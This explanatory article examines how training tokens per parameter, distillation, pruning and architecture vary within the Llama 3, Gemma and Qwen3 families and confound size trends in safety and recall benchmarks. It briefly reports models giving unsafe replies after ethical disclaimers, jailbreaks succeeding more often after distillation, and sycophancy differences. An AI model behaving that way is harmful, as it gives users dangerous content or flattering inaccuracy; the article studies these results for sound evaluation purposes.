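# Overtraining and distillation within model families: what a comparison by model size also measures

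## Model families, size trends and what they assume

Developers who publish language models for anyone to download usually release a model family, meaning several sizes under one name. Google's Gemma 3, for instance, comes in 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B sizes, where B stands for a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Because the members of a family have so much in common, researchers often use them to study size. They measure some behaviour in each member, plot it against parameter count and treat the slope as the effect of making a model larger.

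*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compares models of different sizes on harmful requests. The study generated new adversarial prompts from a database of documented AI incidents, gave them to 24 models and used another model to judge whether each reply was safe. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of unsafe replies was 6.2% for the 1B model, 8.6% for the 4B, 15.6% for the 12B and 14.5% for the 27B. A line fitted to these points slopes upward. A size trend is the change in a behaviour as parameter count rises, and this one is called "inverse scaling" because the larger models do worse.

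Deniz and colleagues read some of the answers by hand and found that the 27B model would open with an ethical disclaimer and then supply the harmful content in full, while the 1B model refused. The 1B model still answered 96.3% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, so it was not refusing everything. On the same benchmark, by contrast, the share of unsafe answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models falls slightly with size, from 1.4% at 4B to 0.9% at 27B.

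Four points, with the last lower than the third, are weak evidence for any trend line. The bigger problem is the assumption behind the line, that the models in a family differ only in size. This assumption often stays implicit, but *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of 121 models by an overlapping team, states it outright. It treats comparisons within Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 as controlled, on the grounds that the members of each family share an architecture and later-stage training and "differ only in size". It cites the developers' own technical reports as support.

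One of those reports, Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes how Meta trained its smaller models for much longer, relative to their size, than its largest one. Meta also used the largest model to improve the smaller ones. So models in the same family can also differ in how much text they were trained on per parameter, and in whether they learned partly from a larger model.

### Tokens and the stages of training

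A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not behave like an assistant until post-training turns it into one. For Llama 3, post-training meant several rounds of fine-tuning on example conversations and on human preferences between answers. Meta also built safety measures into this stage, after filtering unsafe websites out of the pre-training text.

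If a developer trains a 1B model and a 10B model on the same 2 trillion tokens, the small model gets 2,000 pre-training tokens per parameter and the large one gets 200. To make the ratios equal, the developer would have to train the large model on ten times as much text as the small one. Changing a model's size therefore always changes its token count, its ratio of tokens to parameters, or both. This gives "differ only in size" at least two meanings, one where the models share a token count and one where they share a ratio, and the size trend under one may not match the trend under the other.

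### The compute-optimal ratio

The usual yardstick for tokens per parameter comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They studied how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the same budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Guidance from 2020 recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers had followed that advice. For example, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and about one training token for each.

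Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate how best to divide training compute between parameters and tokens. First, they took the lowest loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, that any run reached at each amount of compute. Second, they fixed nine amounts of compute and varied the model size within each, which showed a clear size at which loss was lowest. Third, they fitted a formula to all the results. All three methods indicated that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion, with only small differences between the estimates. The older guidance was wrong partly because it relied on losses from the middle of long runs, which are higher than the losses of runs planned to stop at that point.

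Chinchilla, a 70B model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, used the same compute as the much larger Gopher and beat it across a wide range of tasks. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb for compute-optimal training, which splits a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens to get the lowest loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio hardly changes as the budget grows because loss falls at almost the same rate with extra parameters as with extra tokens.

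### Why small models get far more than 20

The rule counts only the cost of training. A model that people use also costs something every time it reads or writes a token, about two operations per parameter, and a popular model may process trillions of tokens over its life. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added this to the bill:

total compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × tokens in use

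They then fixed the quality a developer wants and searched for the way to reach it with the least total compute. The number of parameters appears in both the training and inference terms, so a smaller model uses less compute on every token it processes. But it needs a longer training run to make up the lost quality.

A developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13B model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use can cut total compute by 17% by training a 7B model on more text instead. The saving grows with demand. At the quality of a 30B model and 10 trillion tokens of use, a 13.6B model with 2.84 times the training text uses the least total compute, a saving of 28%. For a model that few people will use, the compute-optimal split between model size and training text is still about right.

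This reasoning would fail if small models soon stopped improving. Sardana and colleagues tested this by training 47 models of up to 6 billion parameters, on 10 or more tokens per parameter. Loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter in their smallest model, and at up to 1,000 in the larger ones. It fell more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios would predict, so extra text helped less and less, but they found no point at which it stopped helping.

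Overtraining means training a model on more than the compute-optimal number of tokens. The term is easily confused with overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse on new text. Developers overtrain deliberately, for economic reasons, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the practice as common for models that will serve many requests. The degree of overtraining tends to vary within a family. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* puts Meta's largest model close to the compute-optimal point and the smaller ones far beyond it.

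Overtraining has also grown quickly. Among downloadable models, the number of training tokens per parameter has risen 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to *Open-weight models*, a data page from the research group Epoch AI. By August 2025, recent models were trained on around 400 tokens per parameter, 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. In Epoch AI's table of individual models, the number runs from about 2 for BLOOM, in July 2022, to about 440 for EXAONE 4.0 32B three years later.

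These figures are based on active parameters, the ones a model uses for any given token. Most models in the table use all their parameters for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction. Kimi K2, a very large mixture-of-experts model, has 484 training tokens per active parameter but fewer than 16 per total parameter. When a size comparison includes both types of model, researchers need to choose which count to use before they can identify the overtrained ones.

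### Learning from a larger model

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to match the outputs of another model, the teacher. The student may imitate text the teacher wrote or match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. A model pre-trained from scratch starts from random weights and learns from text alone, without a teacher.

If the largest member of the family is the teacher, only the smaller members are trained with one. A comparison between the largest model and the smaller ones then measures the effect of having a teacher as well as the effect of parameter count.

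Another part of *aiXamine* shows how much this could matter. Deniz and colleagues compared an 8B Llama model with a version of the same size and architecture that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1. The distilled version lost nearly all its robustness to adversarially reworded questions, while a different distillation method did only moderate damage to the same base model. DeepSeek made the distilled version outside the Llama family, so the result does not show how Meta's own small models turned out, but it does show that parameter count alone does not determine this kind of behaviour.

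### Safety behaviours, and what it means to inherit one

Six safety behaviours matter for the comparisons that follow:

- refusal, or declining harmful requests (with over-refusal, declining harmless ones, as its usual cost);
- toxicity, or producing hateful or abusive language, which researchers normally score with an automatic classifier;
- bias, such as filling a gap in a question with a stereotype;
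- truthfulness, including whether a model repeats popular misconceptions;
- sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy;
- resistance to harmful fine-tuning, meaning how well a model's safeguards survive when someone trains it further on harmful examples.

Averaging these into a single safety score is risky. Deniz and colleagues looked at a leaderboard that combines nine tests, seven of refusal and two that scan a model's output for harmful language. The seven refusal tests ranked models much as the new *SSP-Bench* prompts did, with a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The average of all nine had a correlation of about zero with the *SSP-Bench* ranking, because models that scored better on one kind of test tended to score worse on the other. A safety score that stays flat as models get larger could therefore hide a rise in one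 behaviour and a fall in another.

A student model inherits a safety behaviour when it has that behaviour because its teacher did. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found something close to this: patterns in how a model's written reasoning leads to refusal also appeared in a second model distilled from the same teacher. But students don't always inherit safety behaviour. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) tried using distillation to prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In the three larger students it tested, of 12 to 14 billion parameters, jailbreaks succeeded more often after distillation, by between 0.9 and 8.4 percentage points. When students do inherit their teacher's safety behaviour, the small models in a family should resemble the large one more closely,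 which would flatten the size trend regardless of how size alone affects safety.

### Hidden variables

Primary-school children with bigger shoes read better because they are older and have had more schooling. Age is a hidden variable in a chart that plots only shoe size and reading, since it changes with shoe size and affects reading. In a model family, tokens per parameter and the presence of a teacher can be hidden variables in the same way. If they affect a behaviour in the same direction as size does, they exaggerate the trend. If they affect it in the opposite direction, they can hide or reverse the trend. They can also create a trend where size has no effect. The four Gemma 3 rates are compatible with any of these possibilities.

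Comparing models within a family removes some of the differences between them. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal was more alike within families than between them and attributed this to shared post-training, although the pattern was not statistically significant with so few generations per family. But a shared family name does little to guarantee that models were trained the same way. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared sycophancy in Google's larger Gemini Pro and smaller Gemini Flash models. Pro was more sycophantic than Flash in generation 2.5 and slightly less sycophantic in generation 3.0. Pro was the larger model both times, so something other than size must explain the reversal. A change in training is the obvious candidate, though the study could not confirm one.

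Statistical controls help only with the variables included in the analysis. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot and found that larger open-weight models complied less often. Their regression includes size, release date and model family, but not training tokens or distillation. Since tokens per parameter have roughly tripled every year, release date probably captures part of the effect of training tokens. The family term adjusts only for what all models in a family share, so the size estimate still includes the effects of any training differences between a family's small and large models.

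## How the members of Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen were trained

To account for training differences, researchers need to know how many tokens each model was trained on and whether it had a teacher model. Much of this is public for Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen3, but it is spread over several documents. Meta gives its figures for Llama 3.1 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* and those for Llama 3.2, a later pair of smaller models, in a model card (Nous Research hosts a copy). Google gives its figures in *Gemma 2* (2024) and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), and Alibaba's Qwen team gives its figures in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

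The table gives each model's pre-training tokens per parameter, rounded to two significant figures. T stands for trillion. The Gemma parameter counts include embeddings, the numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary, but not the separate component that most Gemma 3 models use to read images. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 counts are the sizes in the models' names. The last column shows whether the developer used a larger model in post-training, for example to write answers for the smaller one to imitate.

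| Model | Parameters | Pre-training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Pre-training | Larger model used in post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | about 15T | 1,900 | from scratch | Llama 3.1 405B |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | about 15T | 210 | from scratch | Llama 3.1 405B |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 15.6T | 39 | from scratch | none |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.23B | up to 9T | up to 7,300 | pruned from Llama 3.1 8B, distilled from 8B and 70B | not stated |
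| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.21B | up to 9T | up to 2,800 | pruned from Llama 3.1 8B, distilled from 8B and 70B | not stated |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.61B | 2T | 760 | distilled, teacher unnamed | yes, unnamed |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.24B | 8T | 870 | distilled, teacher unnamed | yes, unnamed |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.2B | 13T | 480 | from scratch | yes, unnamed |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.00B | 2T | 2,000 | distilled, teacher unnamed | yes, unnamed |
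| Gemma 3 4B | 3.88B | 4T | 1,000 | distilled, teacher unnamed | yes, unnamed |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11.8B | 12T | 1,000 | distilled, teacher unnamed | yes, unnamed |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.0B | 14T | 520 | distilled, teacher unnamed | yes, unnamed |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6B | about 36T | 60,000 | from scratch | Qwen3 32B or 235B-A22B |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7B | about 36T | 21,000 | from scratch | Qwen3 32B or 235B-A22B |
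| Qwen3 4B | 4B | about 36T | 9,000 | from scratch | Qwen3 32B or 235B-A22B |
| Qwen3 8B | 8B | about 36T | 4,500 | from scratch | Qwen3 32B or 235B-A22B |
| Qwen3 14B | 14B | about 36T | 2,600 | from scratch | Qwen3 32B or 235B-A22B |
| Qwen3 32B | 32B | about 36T | 1,100 | from scratch | none |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 30B (3B active) | about 36T | 12,000 active, 1,200 total | from scratch | Qwen3 32B or 235B-A22B |
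| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 235B (22B active) | about 36T | 1,600 active, 150 total | from scratch | none |

The ratio of training tokens to parameters ranges from about twice the compute-optimal value of 20, for Llama 3.1 405B, to 3,000 times that value, for Qwen3 0.6B. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Scaling with Collapse* that the ratio often falls as size rises in public model families, and most of the table fits that pattern. Across families, the link between size and overtraining is much weaker. Qwen3 32B had more tokens per parameter than Gemma 2 9B, a model less than a third of its size. Among models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, the ratio is 870 for Gemma 2, 1,900 for Llama 3.1 and 4,500 for Qwen3.

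### Llama 3.1 and Qwen3: similar tokens at every size

Within each of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, the models were trained on nearly the same number of tokens. The number of tokens per parameter is therefore roughly inversely proportional to model size. Qwen3 32B has 53 times as many parameters as Qwen3 0.6B and one fifty-third of the tokens per parameter. In Llama 3.1, the number of tokens per parameter varies by a factor of 49.

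Within Qwen3, a model's size and its ratio of training tokens to parameters determine each other. A chart of a behaviour against size, on a logarithmic scale, would look the same if the axis were relabelled "tokens per parameter" and reversed. Adding the ratio to a regression wouldn't separate the two effects. If refusal rose steadily from the 0.6B model to the 32B, extra parameters and milder overtraining would fit the data equally well. Researchers need models from outside the family to tell them apart.

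The dense Qwen3 models, which use all their parameters for every token, increase fairly evenly in size, but the largest was trained differently from the rest. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as particularly well suited to studying how performance changes with parameter count because they offer "a smooth continuum of sizes". However, the Qwen team put only Qwen3 32B and the much larger Qwen3 235B-A22B through a full post-training process, then used these two as teachers for all the smaller models. Five of the six dense models are therefore students, and their teachers may have included the sixth, Qwen3 32B.

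On a chart of the dense Qwen3 models, only the step from 14B to 32B also involves a change in post-training method, so a sudden change in behaviour there could come from that switch. Behaviour inherited through distillation could also hide an effect of size by making the smaller models resemble the 32B. The problem is clear with the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3 30B-A3B, which has nearly as many total parameters as the 32B and saw the same amount of text, but was distilled like the smaller models. Comparing base models would avoid the problem, but only for behaviours that appear before post-training. Refusal is a poor candidate because it comes mostly from post-training.

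The Qwen team used older Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code for Qwen3's pre-training data. By a broad definition, then, every Qwen3 model is partly distilled from Qwen2.5, even if it was trained "from scratch". This shouldn't distort comparisons within the family much, since all sizes were trained on the synthetic text, but Qwen3 does differ in this respect from families trained mainly on human writing.

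Meta used the 405B Llama 3.1 model to improve both the 8B and the 70B in post-training, so these two don't differ in whether a larger model helped train them. The 8B was still trained on about nine times as many tokens per parameter as the 70B.

The same training data can also affect small and large models differently. Meta tested this in the last phase of pre-training, when it lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and can feed the model selected high-quality text. Adding the training questions from two maths benchmarks improved the 8B model's results on those benchmarks by 24.0% and 6.4%, but the 405B model gained almost nothing. Meta left such benchmark questions out of this phase when it trained the released models, so this effect doesn't explain their scores.

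### Gemma 2 and Gemma 3: more tokens for larger models

Google took a different approach with Gemma 2 and trained the larger models on more text. From the 2B model to the 27B, parameters rise about tenfold and tokens 6.5-fold, so the ratio of tokens to parameters varies less than twofold. Gemma 2 therefore comes fairly close to a family with a shared ratio. However, Google distilled the 2B and 9B models during pre-training and trained only the 27B from scratch.

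Google distilled the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models because training small models on more text was bringing less and less improvement. A teacher's probabilities carry more information per token than the text alone, and Google hoped that using them would have the same effect as training on more text than it had available. Google says the two models saw over 50 times the compute-optimal number of tokens. If compute-optimal means 20 tokens per parameter, the figure is roughly 40 times. By either estimate, both models are heavily overtrained as well as distilled.

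The exact ratios depend on whether the parameter count includes embeddings. The embeddings for Gemma 2's 256,000-entry vocabulary make up 23% of the 2B model's parameters but only 4% of the 27B's. Without embeddings, the ratios for the 2B, 9B and 27B become 990, 960 and 500. The 2B then has the highest ratio, whereas the 9B has the highest in the table. The difference between these two models is too small to use in explaining a size trend.

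Google doesn't name the teacher, but in a smaller test of distillation it trained a 2B student with a 7B teacher, choosing those sizes to resemble its "target distillation from 27B to 9B". This suggests that Gemma 2 27B was the teacher for Gemma 2 9B, and perhaps for Gemma 2 2B too. If so, a chart of the Gemma 2 base models compares students with their own teacher.

The three Gemma 2 models differ less clearly in post-training. Google describes a single recipe in which a larger model wrote most of the example answers. The 27B is the largest Gemma 2 model, so the larger model used for it must have come from outside the family. All three sizes may therefore have learned some of their assistant behaviour from the same unnamed model, which could narrow the differences between them.

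Google distilled every size of Gemma 3, including the 27B, so the family, unlike Gemma 2, has no from-scratch model to compare with the distilled ones. The number of training tokens per parameter varies more than in Gemma 2, from 2,000 for the 1B to 520 for the 27B, but the 4B and the 12B each had about 1,000. Those two models also have the same image component and maximum input length.

In *SSP-Bench*, Gemma 3 12B gave unsafe replies nearly twice as often as the 4B. A difference in tokens per parameter can't explain that rise, because the ratio is about the same for both models. The rise could still come from size, from the threefold increase in total tokens, or from a difference in distillation that Google hasn't described. Comparisons of the 1B with the 4B and of the 12B with the 27B are harder to interpret, because the ratio roughly halves at each of those steps.

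### Llama 3.2: small models cut from a larger one

Llama 3.1 has no model below 8B, so researchers who want smaller Llama models have to take them from another release. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, for instance, lists the Llama sizes as 1B, 3B, 8B and 70B. The 1B and 3B models belong to Llama 3.2, and Meta made them very differently from the 8B and 70B.

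Meta explains in its release announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), that it pruned the 1B and 3B models from Llama 3.1 8B. It then trained them further, using the probabilities of the 8B and 70B models as targets, to recover the ability lost in pruning. A chart from 1B to 70B therefore includes two pruned and distilled models, followed by the two larger models used to train them. The training method changes between 3B and 8B, where the version changes from 3.2 to 3.1, but a chart labelled only "Llama 3" doesn't show this.

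It's also unclear how to count tokens per parameter for a pruned model. The table counts only the tokens that Meta lists for Llama 3.2, which is up to 9 trillion. But the 1B and 3B started with parameters taken from the 8B, which may have already been trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Adding those would raise the maximum ratios from 7,300 to about 20,000 for the 1B and from 2,800 to about 7,500 for the 3B. The compute-optimal rule describes models that start from random weights, so it doesn't settle which count is right.

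Llama 3.2 also includes 11B and 90B models that can read images. Meta built them by adding image components to Llama 3.1 text models, and left the language parameters unchanged during that stage to preserve their text abilities. The sizes in the models' names include the image parameters, so a chart of text behaviour would show the 11B as a step up in size from the 8B, even though much of the difference is in parameters that handle images.

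### What the developers leave out

Meta gives an exact count of 15.6 trillion tokens only for the 405B, and describes the corpus for the family as a whole as "about 15T" tokens. The table's ratios for the 8B and 70B are less certain because they assume that both models were trained on the whole corpus.

Bergsma and colleagues lacked exact token counts for some of the public models they compared with their own. They note that Meta reports "up to" 9 trillion tokens for Llama 3.2, and that the counts for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 are approximate. They were also unsure whether the smaller Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models were trained on all the data used for the largest. They assumed so when they included the models in a table of results, but left them out of the main comparison.

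That doubt seems too strong for Qwen3. The Qwen team states that "all Qwen3 models" saw over 30 trillion tokens in the first stage of pre-training. It then describes about 5 trillion tokens of science, code and reasoning text and hundreds of billions of tokens from long documents, for a total of around 36 trillion. Bergsma and colleagues point out that training the small models for this long would use compute inefficiently. Developers who overtrain accept that inefficiency on purpose, so it is weak evidence against the figures.

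It is reasonable to doubt that Meta trained the Llama 3.1 8B on the full corpus, but this affects the size of the gap between the 8B and the 405B more than its direction. If Meta had trained the 8B on only half the corpus, it would have used about 940 training tokens per parameter, still 24 times as many as for the 405B.

The phrase "up to" matters more for Llama 3.2, because the 3B may have seen far fewer than 9 trillion tokens. The model card copied by Nous Research lists 370,000 hours of GPU time for training the 1B and 460,000 for the 3B, which is only 1.2 times as much computing time for a model with 2.6 times the parameters. If both ran equally efficiently and the 1B saw the full 9 trillion tokens, the 3B saw fewer than half as many, and its ratio of tokens to parameters was closer to 1,300 than 2,800. The 1B may have used the hardware less efficiently, so this calculation can't establish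 the real count, but it is a good reason to treat 2,800 as an upper limit.

Google gives a token count for every Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 model but doesn't name a teacher. The largest Gemma 3 model presumably had a teacher from outside the family, since the family has no larger model. A Gemini model is a plausible candidate because Google designed Gemma 3 alongside Gemini. Google also doesn't specify whether all four Gemma 3 sizes had the same teacher. That could matter, because Google's own tests found that a smaller teacher worked better in short training runs and a larger one in long runs.

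Without knowing which model was the teacher, researchers can't test it for the behaviour they find in the student. They also can't calculate the total compute used in training. Bergsma and colleagues compared the Gemma models with Celerity, a family they trained from scratch with the same ratio of training tokens to parameters at every size. The two families had similar accuracy for a given amount of training compute when the calculation left out Gemma's teacher. Gemma looked worse when the calculation included the compute the teacher used to produce its probabilities, and worse still when it also included the teacher's own training.

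Google disclosed even less about its next generation. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers five models but gives no token counts, doesn't mention a teacher, and describes the pre-training method only as similar to Gemma 3's. Google distilled every Gemma 3 model, so it probably distilled these too. Without token counts, nobody outside the company can calculate their ratios of training tokens to parameters. The description of the 12B model as "trained from scratch" doesn't establish that it learned without a teacher, because the phrase comes in an account of the model's new design, which takes in images and sound without separate components to process them.

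*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives a fuller disclosure, naming both the starting model and the teacher for each of two base models. NVIDIA built Lightning 3.5 from the earlier Nano 3, with the larger Super 3 as teacher, and Super 3.5 from Super 3, with Ultra 3 as teacher. It distilled each on 1 trillion tokens but used a different formula for matching the teacher. A researcher comparing the two can therefore see that they differ in teacher and method as well as size. Calculating their tokens per parameter would still require adding the tokens that Nano 3 and Super 3 were trained on before distillation began.

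### Other differences that change with size

Developers also change a model's design as they scale it up. They can add parameters by adding layers, the successive steps in which a model processes its input, or by making each layer wider. Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B both have 28 layers, the 4B and 8B both have 36, the 14B has 40, and the 32B has 64. The largest increase in layers is between the 14B and the 32B, where the post-training method also changes, so readers can't separate the effects of these two changes using a chart of the dense models.

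Depth can affect a model's performance independently of its parameter count. While developing *Gemma 2*, Google compared two 9B models with the same number of parameters, one deeper and one wider. The deeper one averaged 52.0 on four benchmarks and the wider one 50.8. The difference is small, and the benchmarks measure ability rather than safety.

Small models also tend to save parameters by tying their embeddings, which means using the same table of numbers to read tokens and to predict them. Qwen3 ties its embeddings up to 4B and uses separate tables from 8B upwards. The two small Llama 3.2 models also tie theirs. All three sizes of Gemma 2 do, so tying can't contribute to a size trend in that family.

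The smallest models often have fewer features too. Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B have a context length of 32,000 tokens, and the larger Qwen3 models have 128,000. The same limits apply to Gemma 3 1B and the larger Gemma 3 models, and the 1B is the only one that can't process images. A safety test with very long prompts would put the smallest models at a disadvantage for reasons that have little to do with how they learned to refuse. The limit should matter much less on short text prompts, although the image data in Gemma 3's training could still have some effect.

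According to *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, Google included audio in the pre-training data for the three smallest models by total parameters but not for the two largest. The models' order by size also depends on how parameters are counted. E2B has 2.3 billion "effective" parameters out of 5 billion in total, and E4B has 4.5 billion out of 8 billion. Much of the remainder is extra embeddings attached to each layer. The 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, is the second largest by total parameters, but it uses 3.8 billion for each token, fewer than E4B's effective count. A size trend in Gemma 4 could therefore change direction depending on which count is used.

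Release dates can also vary with size. Meta released the original Llama 3 8B and 70B in April 2024, intending them for use in English. In July it released Llama 3.1, which added the first 405B and new versions of the 8B and 70B, with support for more languages and longer inputs. "Llama 3 8B" and "Llama 3.1 8B" are therefore different models of the same size. The 1B and 3B came in September, so they are newer than the larger Llama 3.1 models. Regressions that adjust for release date, as Nakao and Takemoto's did, may also remove part of the difference between the two smallest models and the Llama 3.1 ones.

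## What extra training tokens do to a small model

Overtraining keeps lowering a small model's loss, as Sardana and colleagues found. But loss is an average over every token the model predicts, so it can fall while some abilities improve a lot and others barely change. Loss also describes only the base model, and a base model with a lower loss can still turn out worse after fine-tuning than one with less pre-training.

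### Room for facts

How far longer training can make up for small size depends partly on how much each parameter can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this by generating biographies of up to 20 million invented people and training models on these texts alone. Each biography gave details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. Almost all the details were random, so a model couldn't work one out from another and had to store them. Allen-Zhu and Li could also calculate how many bits the details take up, and so how many bits each model had stored.

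Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, across a wide range of depths, widths and architectures. With 100 exposures per fact, their main architecture stored about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one appearance of a fact in any wording, so one pass through a large body of web text can include thousands of exposures to a famous fact and only a handful to an obscure one. The researchers suggest that training beyond 1,000 exposures may not raise capacity further.

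At 2 bits per parameter, Qwen3 0.6B could store about 1.2 billion bits of facts and Qwen3 32B about 64 billion. If that rate is an upper limit, training the smaller model on more tokens can't close the gap.

A small model trained on web text may hold far fewer facts than it has room for, though. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models on a mix of one part useful text to seven parts junk. After 100 exposures to each fact, these models stored a twentieth as many useful bits as models trained without the junk. After 1,000 exposures, they came within a factor of 1.3 of what models trained without junk had stored after 100. So when most of the text is junk, longer training can add many facts before the model reaches its capacity.

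Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, looked for the same contrast in models trained on realistic data. They trained models of between 40 million and 8 billion parameters at nine fixed compute budgets and found the best size for each kind of test. At the same budget, the best model for factual questions was larger and trained on less text than the best model for coding tasks. A developer who overtrains a small model instead of training a larger one on the same budget therefore gives up more factual knowledge than coding ability.

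Roberts and colleagues tested whether facts needed more parameters than code only because the training data contained more factual text. They varied the shares of each at their smallest compute budget and found that more relevant data raised the best model size for both skills. With equal shares, facts still needed more parameters than code. The study used code as a stand-in for reasoning, so the result may not apply to every skill that doesn't rely on recall.

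*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that knowledge retrieval keeps improving with model size, while the gains from reasoning mostly stop at about 8B parameters. The study compared models within existing series, so differences in training could account for part of the trend.

### Facts and skills in released models

If parameter count limits how many facts a model can store, newer models should recall no more than older models of the same size, even if they reason much better. Li (2026) tested this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* with 1,400 questions, ranging from common knowledge to the founding years of obscure institutions and the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Across 93 open models, size alone accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy, and a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points. For mixture-of-experts models,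 total parameters predicted accuracy better than active parameters did.

Li then added release dates for 100 open models published between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, accuracy on the probes rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that require a lot of reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month at a given size. Scores on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, rose by only 0.03 points a month, though just 10 models had published scores.

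The first version of the study became known for claiming that factual recall could reveal the sizes of closed models. Two researchers reproduced the analysis in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and found serious problems. The code set negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, and agreed that the method couldn't reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. The revised version removes 89 questions, stops penalising wrong answers and gives wide ranges instead of single estimates.

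The result on release dates held up much better. The two critics repeated the analysis with adjustments for developer and model family, without the reasoning modes, and under both ways of scoring. They found no meaningful improvement over time in any version.

Tokens per parameter in open models roughly tripled each year for much of this period, so the result suggests that heavier overtraining added little factual recall at a given size. This is an inference, because neither Li nor the critics included token counts in their regressions. Developers also changed what they trained on, and using more code and synthetic text, for example, could have crowded out rare facts and cancelled a gain from longer training. Li's margin of error also allows a gain of up to about 4 points a year, roughly the gain from having 1.8 times as many parameters.

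The rise in reasoning scores is also hard to attribute to extra tokens alone, since better data, distillation and reinforcement learning could all have contributed. The LessWrong post raises the question of whether small models improved mainly because developers spent more and more compute on them. The experiments by Roberts and colleagues are stronger evidence on this point because they varied the number of tokens directly.

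Some individual models also fall far from the trend. Llama 3.1 70B recalled as much as a typical model about four times its size. Several small Qwen models recalled only as much as models with well under half their parameters. The small Qwen3 models are among the most overtrained in the table above, so a high ratio of tokens to parameters doesn't guarantee good recall.

### What this predicts for hallucination and memorisation

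A model hallucinates when it states something false as if it were fact. For questions that a model has to answer from memory, a rough breakdown is:

rate of invented answers ≈ share of answers the model lacks × share of those on which it guesses

The first factor should depend mainly on parameter count, once a model has seen the facts often enough. The second depends much more on post-training, which can teach a model to answer "I don't know". Li found that models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about founding years but fewer than 1% of questions about capitals. Any four-digit number in a plausible range looks like a founding year, so guessing is easy. Li also found that recent Claude Opus models scored lower than an earlier one, probably because they declined to answer more often, not because they had stored fewer facts.

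Extra tokens should still leave a small model with many gaps in its knowledge, even if they help it to recognise those gaps. A size trend in hallucination about rare facts is therefore more likely than most to be a real effect of size. Summarising a supplied document faithfully depends on reading skill instead, so an overtrained small model should come closer to the larger models in its family on that task.

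Verbatim memorisation, or reproducing passages of the training text, also takes up storage. Li cites a 2025 estimate by Morris and colleagues that models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Dividing this by the number of training tokens per parameter gives about 0.09 bits of storage per token for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.002 bits for the 8B. The 405B has nearly 50 times as much storage per token, though neither model could store more than a small fraction of its training text.

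If the 405B model reproduced more of its training text than the 8B model, the cause could be its size, its lower ratio of training tokens to parameters, or both. Extra tokens could either increase or reduce memorisation. New text uses the same limited storage, which should make the model less likely to retain any one passage, but repeated text gives the model more chances to store it.

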